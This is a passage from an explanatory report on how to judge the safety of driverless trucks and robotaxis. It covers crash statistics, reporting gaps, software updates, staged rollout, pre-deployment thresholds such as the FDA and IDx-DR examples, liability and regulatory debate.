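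Aurora reported no "Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" in its first 100,000 miles, a phrase that leaves out crashes the company blames on others. The human benchmark includes crashes of every kind, so the two aren't directly comparable. Leaving out such crashes can make a large difference. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's robotaxi was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of its 64 crashes. Counting only those 10 would have made Waymo's crash rate appear 95% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

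The evidence could improve quickly if Aurora meets its target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If 200 trucks each drove 1,000 miles a day, they would cover 1.8 million miles in nine days. If they had no police-reported crashes over that distance, it would be enough to test their rate of such crashes against the human rate. The same test would take about six weeks for injuries, which require 8.1 million miles without an injury crash, and about two and a half years for deaths, which require 185 million miles without a fatal crash.

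Unlike Aurora, Kodiak had no record of driverless long-haul trucking on public highways when Heavy Duty Trucking reported on its plans in September. It does run trucks with empty cabs on private roads in West Texas for an oilfield supplier. This work tests whether its trucks can operate for long periods without anyone aboard, but it involves little of the traffic or speed of an interstate.

### Why robotaxi results don't transfer to trucks

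Waymo's largest gains are in crashes that interstate trucks seldom face, because interstates have no cross traffic and few pedestrians. Collisions at intersections and crashes with pedestrians and cyclists make up 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided.

Rear-end crashes are the closest thing to a highway hazard in Waymo's data, and they show the smallest improvement in the table. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Teoh and colleagues. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. Even if a driverless truck kept its distance equally well, other drivers would still run into its trailer at speeds that can be fatal.

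The two records also cover different speeds. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 28 happened while the Waymo was standing still and only one when it was going 45 mph or faster. A system can do very well in those conditions without ever having to recognise a stopped vehicle from 400 feet away or stop an 80,000-pound truck on a wet road. Aurora's trucks also need their own evidence because the results are for Waymo's software and sensors, and Aurora built its own.

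### What crash reports contain and leave out

Almost all of these figures rest on NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal rule that since 2021 has required companies to report a crash if the vehicle was driving itself at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The agency wrote the rule mainly to find defects, and its data are less useful for calculating crash rates.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but the others don't, so it's impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash for every company that files reports, without needing mileage. However, a company could still crash far too often even if its mix of crash types looks reassuring.

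NHTSA amended the order in June 2025 to leave out many trivial incidents, so a fall in total reports after that date doesn't show that the vehicles improved. The order's damage threshold is now close to the one for police reports. Waymo (2025) used separate NHTSA files for the periods before and after the change. The change should have little effect on its injury and airbag comparisons, because companies must still report all such crashes.

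Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with separate totals for driving with and without a supervisor, and to stop them from blacking out whole crash descriptions. They consider their own method unsustainable because three people can't read and agree on every description as fleets grow. For trucks, mileage by road type would be just as useful, since the risks per mile differ between interstates and city streets near the terminal.

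### Faults that appeared only in service

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, dragging her about 20 feet.

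Pulling over is normally the safe response, so in this case a safety function caused an injury. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it could reach the side of the road after a collision. Software that moves a truck to the shoulder after a fault must also determine first whether anyone is under or beside the truck.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the behavior. It had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash. In-service monitoring depends on companies disclosing embarrassing facts, and California had the power to stop the service when Cruise did not disclose them.

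Waymo's school-bus fault was discovered without anyone being injured. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which it had already updated in November. The Austin district recorded more violations after the update.

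Crash rates could not have revealed this fault in time. Passing a stopped bus almost never hurts anyone, but it can kill a child, so a company with 82% fewer injury crashes can still have a serious defect. A school district found the fault because it used bus cameras to count violations instead of injuries. The later violations also show that a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a fault.

NHTSA's 2026 investigation of Avride concerns more basic skills, such as changing lanes. The Michigan competency test covers several of these skills, and an evaluator could have run a similar test before launch. An investigation doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect. Avride's crash reports don't include mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether its vehicles crash more often per mile than human drivers or simply drive a lot.

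### How much old evidence survives an update

Every fix changes the software that produced the record. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many releases, which the company pools because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. The pooled record is a fair measure of what the service has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the latest release.

The problem is worse for trucks. Aurora says a recent release allowed a critical expansion of its ODD, and its new trucks have different hardware. Most of its 440,000 miles were therefore driven by an older system on trucks from a different manufacturer.

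The surer engineers are that an update did no harm, the more confidence carries over from the earlier record. Suppose a long record gives 95% confidence that the current software meets its target, and engineers are 99% sure that each update makes it no worse. If these judgements are independent, confidence falls to 86% after ten updates with no new road evidence. If the engineers are only 95% sure each time, it falls to 57%.

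Insurers face a similar question when a fleet moves into new conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* uses Waymo as its example and applies credibility weighting, which in its usual form is:

expected rate = weight × the fleet's own rate + (1 − weight) × a benchmark rate

If an insurer gave 80% weight to Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and 20% to Austin's human benchmark of 3.25, it would expect 1.19 per million miles. The weight is partly a judgement about how similar the old and new conditions are. An insurer that gets the weight wrong can raise its price the next year, but that doesn't help anyone the fleet has hit in the meantime.

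### Regression tests and staged rollout

Before releasing an update, developers run regression tests to check whether the new version still handles the cases that earlier versions handled correctly. For a driving system, these cases include recorded drives, simulated scenarios, track tests, and every past crash and near miss.

An update can raise the overall pass rate and still introduce new faults. Suppose the old version passed 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,930. The new version may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 20 others. Engineers have to look at those 20 individually, because one of them might involve a stopped fire engine.

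In conventional software, testers can trace which functions a change could affect and concentrate on those. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any image, even if the new training pictures all showed school buses, so the tests have to cover everything the truck does. Tests also lose value with repetition, since developers who keep adjusting software until it passes the same cases may be fitting it to those cases. Testing on scenarios the developers have never seen guards against this.

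An update can pass a regression test and still introduce new faults. If none of 10,000 representative scenarios produces a new failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of new failures is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a truck that meets 10 such scenarios an hour could have a new failure as often as every 330 hours or so. Many of these failures would be harmless, but a regression test alone can't show that an update is safe enough for a fleet.

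Developers therefore release updates first with an observer aboard, then to a few vehicles, and then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. If an update caused a serious crash every 100,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each drove 1,000 miles a day would have about 10 such crashes on the first day. If only 10 of the trucks had the update, it would take about 10 days to cause one, and engineers could restore the old version.

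Smaller declines in safety take longer to detect. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, the company would expect about 27 such crashes in 20 million miles instead of 13. An alarm set at 21 crashes would catch the change 89% of the time and go off needlessly about once in 30 updates. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about five weeks. A truck fleet with the human rate of injury crashes would need 36 million miles for the same test, which would take 200 trucks six months at 1,000 miles a day each. By then the developer would probably have changed the software again.

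Some conditions may also be missing from the trial. An update released to a few cars in July would encounter few school buses. Developers need to list the situations that a trial has to include, then wait for them to occur or stage them on a track.

### Approving changes in advance

California's permits define where and how a vehicle may drive. Cruise's 2021 permit covered parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. The department can ask for new evidence before a company goes beyond such limits.

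A rule based on the ODD works for changes in where or how fast the trucks drive. A release that opens new routes, as Aurora's did, is easy to recognise. But the rule would miss a retrained detector that might drive the same roads at the same speeds and be worse at seeing motorcycles. Requiring approval of every release would catch more, but it would also delay fixes for known dangers, such as software that passes stopped school buses.

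The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a way around this dilemma. A company that makes software to find strokes on brain scans, say, can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the model on scans from a new type of scanner.
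2. A protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance the new version must reach and how the company will release it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control the risks.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as each version passes the agreed tests. The company cannot use a version that fails, and a change outside the plan may need a new review. Because the agency fixes the pass mark before the results are known, the company cannot choose a convenient one afterwards.

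A plan for a truck might allow the detector to be retrained if, at each distance and in darkness and rain, the new version missed no more pedestrians, motorcycles or stopped vehicles than the old one. An outside body would keep the test data secret. The plan could also require a set number of miles with an observer and specify the event rates that would force a return to the old version.

In the medical version, a test on 500 scans of actual strokes can measure a detection rate near 95% to within about two percentage points, and that rate is close to what matters for the patient. No test set can measure a truck's death rate, so a plan for trucks would have to rely on substitutes such as detection rates and hard braking, and a software update could change how these relate to deaths. Under the FDA's system, the company runs the tests itself. For trucks, a regulator could keep the test data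 and run the final comparison, so that someone other than the developer checks each new version before it reaches the road.

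## Arguments for and against a fixed threshold before deployment

Road regulators could set a safety threshold in advance, as the FDA does for medical software, and keep driverless trucks off the road until developers proved the trucks met it. Whether they should depends partly on what developers can prove and partly on who should bear the risk in the meantime.

### The case for proof before launch

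Unlike participants in a drug trial, who sign a consent form and can leave, drivers who share I-45 with a driverless truck haven't agreed to the risk. They don't give permission for new human truckers to start work either, but the state tests those truckers first. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason for a public body to decide how much risk is acceptable, but that body must choose the specific threshold on other grounds.

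Developers also gain revenue from an early launch, along with recordings that improve their software, while other road users do not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) cites Tesla, which trains new models on data from cars it has already sold and then updates all of its cars. The paper describes such products as effectively in "public beta-testing". A company that keeps all the benefits of launching early but bears only part of the harm will tend to launch too soon.

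Every truck in a fleet can have the same software fault, while a bad human driver endangers only the people around one truck. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a defective update or a power cut that disables traffic signals could affect hundreds of vehicles at once. A fleet may have a clean record over a few million miles only because no such event has happened yet.

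Another argument for a fixed threshold is that a regulator can shorten an unnecessary delay but cannot reverse a death caused by a driverless truck. Supporters of early launch reply that deaths in crashes involving human-driven trucks, about 15 a day in the United States, are also irreversible. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only if the new trucks might be more dangerous than the drivers they replace.

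### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known argument for early release is RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model estimates how many people die each year. In simplified form:

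deaths in a year = human-driven miles × human death rate + automated miles × automated death rate

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model in which the user supplies the assumptions. These include how quickly automated cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether older ones can receive upgrades, whether people drive more because of them, and whether human drivers become safer. The model doesn't predict any of these.

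Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. The 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all of them over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The table shows two futures from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early release | Late release |
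|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | Already so at launch |
| Automated cars reach 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting costs 520,000 lives. Buyers adopt the late cars faster, but not fast enough to make up for a 20-year delay.

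### What that estimate depends on

Kalra and Groves of RAND assumed that automated cars improve mainly by driving in many different conditions, so cars on sale improve faster than cars in testing. They accept that waiting might cause no extra deaths if developers could make rapid progress without widespread deployment, but they call such progress implausible. It is more plausible now that Waymo can generate artificial sensor data for rare situations. Even so, Waymo's school-bus fault and Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian came to light only after the cars were in service, so developers still learn things from deployment that they don't learn from testing.

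The harm from waiting also depends on whether a delay at launch pushes back everything that follows. Suppose driverless trucks eventually cover 80% of truck miles and are 90% safer than human drivers. At 2024 levels, they would save about 3,800 lives a year, so a testing rule that delayed the whole rollout by one year would lead to about that many additional deaths. But suppose the rule only held back the first 1,000 trucks for a year and later growth caught up. At 1,000 miles a day each, those trucks would replace human driving that kills about six people a year, so if they were 10% safer, the delay would lead to less than one additional death.

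The largest gap in the argument is that it compares cars whose safety is already known. By the method used for the earlier test-mile table, a developer whose trucks are really 10% safer than human drivers would need about 34 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that they are safer. That is a tenth of the miles that large trucks drive in the United States in a year. A regulator who followed the 10% policy would therefore have to rely on other evidence and would sometimes be wrong. If it approved five fleets of equal size, and four were 10% safer than human drivers but one was twice as deadly, the five together would kill 12% more people than human drivers would.

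Kalra herself told RAND that the next question was how to know that cars had reached a given level of safety "before they're widely used". Her work with Groves is therefore a good argument against setting the threshold too high, but not against checking whether cars meet it. She also thought that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the report.

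Koopman and Widen object to making today's road users bear extra risk so that future ones will be safer. The future benefit may never arrive, so a fair calculation has to discount it. This is a strong objection to releasing a truck that is more dangerous than a human driver in the hope that it will improve. It doesn't apply to the policy Kalra and Groves modeled, as long as the vehicles are safer than human drivers from the first day.

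More driving can also cancel out a small improvement. If driverless trucks were 10% safer per mile but cheaper freight increased truck mileage by 11%, the number of deaths would stay about the same. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman prefers to count deaths per person in the population for this reason. One reader replied that extra trips also have value, which a count of deaths leaves out.

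### Which human driver a truck should match

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) proposed allowing automated vehicles on the road once they are safer than the average human driver. If each one replaces an average driver, deaths fall from the start. But the average includes people who drive drunk, speed or fall asleep. The law forbids them to drive that way, so it is hard to see why a company should be allowed to cause as many deaths as those drivers do.

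However, a stricter benchmark can lead to more deaths. Leaving out crashes that involve drunk, speeding or tired truck drivers lowers the human rate from 1.62 to 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with a rate of 1.35 would fail the stricter benchmark, even though replacing every human-driven truck with such trucks would prevent about 890 deaths a year.

That saving assumes the trucks replace average drivers, which depends on who buys them. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, describes many small carriers as "fly-by-night operations" that regularly break basic rules of the road. If large, careful carriers buy driverless trucks first, the drivers replaced will be safer than average. A fleet with a rate of 1.35 that replaced drivers with a rate of 1.08 would cause one extra death every 370 million miles. A sober professional may therefore be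 a more accurate benchmark for trucks, as well as a stricter one.

The legal minimum for a human driver would be a poor threshold. An 18-year-old can legally drive, but Koopman points out that roads full of cars that drove like 18-year-olds could be much more dangerous than today's. Young drivers are a small share of traffic, most improve within a few years, and other drivers compensate for their mistakes.

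The benchmark also has to match the road and the vehicle. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. A driverless truck that drove only on the turnpike could match the state's average death rate and still be far more dangerous than the human drivers around it.

New safety equipment can hide bad driving in the same way, an effect that Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. They cite a study of a driver-assistance feature whose early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off. Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts a truck's crash rate by 20%, and a computer driver then raises it by 11%. The truck would still crash 11% less often than older trucks without the equipment, but with a human driver it would crash 20% less often.

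### Whether fewer deaths can excuse new victims

A fleet can reduce total deaths and still make some people less safe. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) repeats the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in deaths may be unethical if one group becomes safer at another's expense, for example if more cyclists die. Koopman offers an extreme case in which US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi running a red light.

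Koopman expects the public to reject that outcome. He is probably right, but his prediction does not show that the outcome would be wrong, and going back to human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths. A better objection is that nobody should have to choose between human drivers and cars that run red lights. If engineers can fix that fault at a reasonable cost, the lives saved elsewhere do not justify leaving it in place.

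Courts also judge crashes one at a time. Koopman and Widen write that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle anyone to commit one homicide. They want the manufacturer to be liable for careless driving by its computer as a human driver would be, whatever the fleet's overall record.

A standard that forbids any new victims would be impossible to meet, because any change in how vehicles drive will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Proposals usually aim to protect groups instead. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before. For trucks, the groups most at risk might include road workers and people standing beside broken-down cars.

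Mileage can't establish that a truck meets a rule against raising any group's risk of death. If a group makes up 5% of the deaths in truck crashes, a developer would need 3.7 billion miles without a death in that group to show that the group's risk had not risen. Track and simulator tests could at least reveal whether the truck often fails to avoid people in the group.

### How safe people say the vehicles must be

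Surveys suggest that many people want much more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, which found that people might tolerate self-driving vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers. For the risk to be broadly acceptable, the vehicles would have to be about 100 times as safe.

| Required safety, compared with human-driven trucks | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death to prove it with 95% confidence |
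|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.62 | 185 million |
| 4 times as safe | 0.41 | 740 million |
| 5 times as safe | 0.32 | 930 million |
| 100 times as safe | 0.016 | 18.5 billion |

If regulators adopted the strictest of these standards, they would have to reject a truck that prevented nine in ten deaths. Survey answers are also a weak guide to how people will behave once the vehicles are common. But regulators can't ignore public opinion, because public opposition could stop the trucks altogether. The injury researcher Christopher Morrison told Medical Xpress (2017) that RAND's statistical arguments "make good sense" but were not the only consideration.

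People may make these demands partly because they see the crashes a machine causes but not the ones it prevents. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses the term "counterfactual misses" for harm that would not have happened without the AI, such as a freak robotaxi crash. It suggests that companies either eliminate almost all crashes or publicise human crashes that a robotaxi would have avoided. Aurora's account of 29 simulated crashes on I-45 is an example of the second approach and shows its danger, because the company chose the crashes and ran the simulations itself.

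### A numerical threshold that worked

IDx-DR is an AI system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes, and gives a result without a doctor looking at the pictures. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial with numerical targets. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial.

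IDx, the system's maker, discussed the targets with the FDA beforehand. The targets were to detect 85% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and correctly clear 82.5% of patients without it (specificity).

1. An outside company locked the software so that IDx could not change it during the trial.
2. Ten ordinary clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed their eyes and ran the system.
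3. Specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes.
4. Three expert readers graded those images without knowing the system's answers.
5. Outside organisations held the results until the trial ended.

The system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, both above target.

The sensitivity target was less strict than it sounds. The trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and its 95% confidence interval was 81.8% to 91.2%. A regulator setting a limit for trucks would also have to decide whether the best estimate or the confidence bound must meet it. The choice matters a great deal for rare events. After a million miles without a death, the best estimate of a truck's death rate is zero, but the upper confidence bound is 300 deaths per 100 million miles.

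The trial also showed why testing in real clinics matters. An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, meaning it missed 3% of patients with the disease, while the system in the trial missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to lower-quality photographs in the clinics and partly to a better reference standard, because the trial's experts had images that showed more of the eye than the system's did.

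Other eye-screening systems have since gone through similar trials. The maker of IDx-DR ran a new study of a version with a handheld camera at eight clinics in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of a competing system, with more than 1,200 patients in total, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

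### How driving compares with an eye test

The IDx-DR threshold worked because of several conditions that driving only partly meets.

| Condition | IDx-DR | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can establish the right answer | Experts grade each patient's images | Possible for "is a person there?", harder for "what should the truck do?" |
| Serious errors are common enough to count | 25 missed patients out of 198 | Human-driven trucks average one death per 62 million miles |
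| The test resembles ordinary use | Ordinary staff and patients at ten clinics | Roads, weather and traffic vary widely |
| The system stays the same | Locked during the trial | Developers update the software often |
| The developer does not control the evidence | Outside organisations held the software and results | US developers usually collect and judge their own |
| People can correct an error in time | The next annual examination may detect the disease | A person in the road may die within seconds |

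Regulators could change two of these conditions for trucks by requiring a fixed software version and outside control of the test. Deaths would still be too rare for a meaningful count, and there would still not be a year in which to correct a truck's mistake.

An accuracy threshold suits parts of a truck better than the whole vehicle. A regulator could require the system to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 people lying in the road at 431 feet in darkness. About 3,000 varied and independent examples without a miss would support that claim with 95% confidence. This is a lot of work, but a testing body could do it with tracks and secret recordings. The result would still not show how often the truck would kill people. For the complete truck, a limit on how often it crashes or brakes without reason is more useful than a percentage of correct decisions. Such a limit counts failures as other road users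 experience them.

The harm from an eye test's errors is also easier to weigh than the harm from a driverless truck's. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, IDx-DR would miss about 30 with the disease and send about 70 without it to a specialist. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, so a test that misses 13% of cases can still do a lot of good. A driverless truck has to be compared with a much better alternative, because human drivers already deliver most freight.

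### Releasing trucks in stages

If nobody can prove a low death rate before launch, a regulator can limit how many people an unsafe truck could hurt while the evidence accumulates. For example, it could let a fleet double its total mileage each time it completed a stage with an acceptable record. After any number of miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is three deaths over that same distance. The next stage would cover the same distance again, so it should cause no more than about three deaths. Starting from one million miles, the fleet would reach 256 million after eight doublings.

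Without such a limit, the same million miles would not rule out about 1,100 deaths in the first year of a 1,000-truck fleet. A regulator would surely intervene long before that, but only after people had died. The staged rule would also need to allow some deaths, because trucks as safe as human drivers would average about four deaths over 256 million miles. The regulator should set the permitted number for each stage in advance, so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure after a crash.

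A company can expand through staged release, as Waymo did in Phoenix, where its driverless mileage rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to IIHS. The weakness of staged release is that people near the first few trucks face the most uncertain risk but have no more say in it than anyone else.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to hold back a dangerous truck even if no regulator has noticed the danger. Suppose the developer had to pay $10 million in damages for every death. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would cost it 16 cents a mile in damages, while a fleet ten times as deadly would cost $1.62. An insurer that had to cover the difference could demand test results that the developer would never publish.

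Damages can be much higher than that. Fong reports that C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, recently lost a $604 million suit, and that the Supreme Court has ruled that brokers can be liable for crashes caused by the carriers they book. Brokers therefore have a reason to ask whether a driverless fleet is safe before giving it a load. In medicine, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the doctors who use it, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

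A company can't pay damages greater than its assets and insurance, so a start-up may take risks that an established carrier would avoid. Insurers also have little data on driverless trucking for setting premiums. Koopman and Widen describe US law on negligent driving by a computer as far from clear, so victims could face long and expensive lawsuits.

### Audits and the power to stop a fleet

An independent auditor can look for faults that no truck has yet encountered on the road, such as a shared power supply or a missing test of the start-up procedure. But as the Nimrod case showed, an auditor who signs off without checking properly gives no protection.

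After launch, a regulator can compare a fleet's crashes with a limit set in advance. Human-driven trucks would average 7.4 injury crashes over 20 million miles, which 200 trucks could cover in 100 days. If the regulator suspended any fleet that reached 13 injury crashes within that distance, it would have about a 4% chance of wrongly suspending a fleet as safe as human drivers. It would have about a 72% chance of suspending a fleet with twice the human rate, and would almost certainly suspend one with three times the rate.

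When considering a recall, the US regulator NHTSA normally looks for a specific defect. Koopman points out that recalls don't tend to target a vehicle merely because it crashes more often than others for unknown reasons. A fleet with a poor record but no identifiable fault could therefore stay on the road. A numerical limit could be more useful after launch than before it, because by then the fleet has driven enough miles to test whether it meets the limit. But companies would have to report their mileage, which federal rules don't require.

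The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) credits a combination of controlled crash tests and real accident data with making ordinary cars safer. Tests of driverless trucks would have to examine how they drive as well as how they protect people in a crash.

### What companies, drivers and officials want

Aurora supports federal regulation. In a company post, Interiano writes that the industry has been asking for "clear rules and strong oversight", and backs bills on safety cases and a national safety data repository. The post doesn't propose a maximum crash rate. Federal rules would help Aurora by replacing requirements that vary by state, but a shared data repository would also make the company's claims easier to check.

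Teamsters California (2026) sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on August 5, claiming that it circumvented the law when it adopted its rules for driverless trucks. The union says the suit is meant to protect the public. Its members also stand to lose their jobs, which is a reason to check its safety claims but not to dismiss them. California has meanwhile begun issuing permits to test heavy trucks, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive them (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's new course "obstructionist".

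The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, has raised a narrower concern about the safety of the warning beacons that FMCSA approved in October (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*).

Koopman wants developers to meet several thresholds together, so a very low crash rate could not make up for endangering one group or breaking traffic law without good reason. Once a truck met them all, he would let it launch without waiting for further improvement. He and Kalra agree that regulators shouldn't demand perfection, but he would require much more than evidence of a lower expected death toll.

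Officials have also differed in emphasis. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, warned in 2016 that people would die while regulators waited for perfect vehicles. A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles was unjustifiable unless they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. This threshold is low, since even a very small expected reduction in harm would satisfy it.
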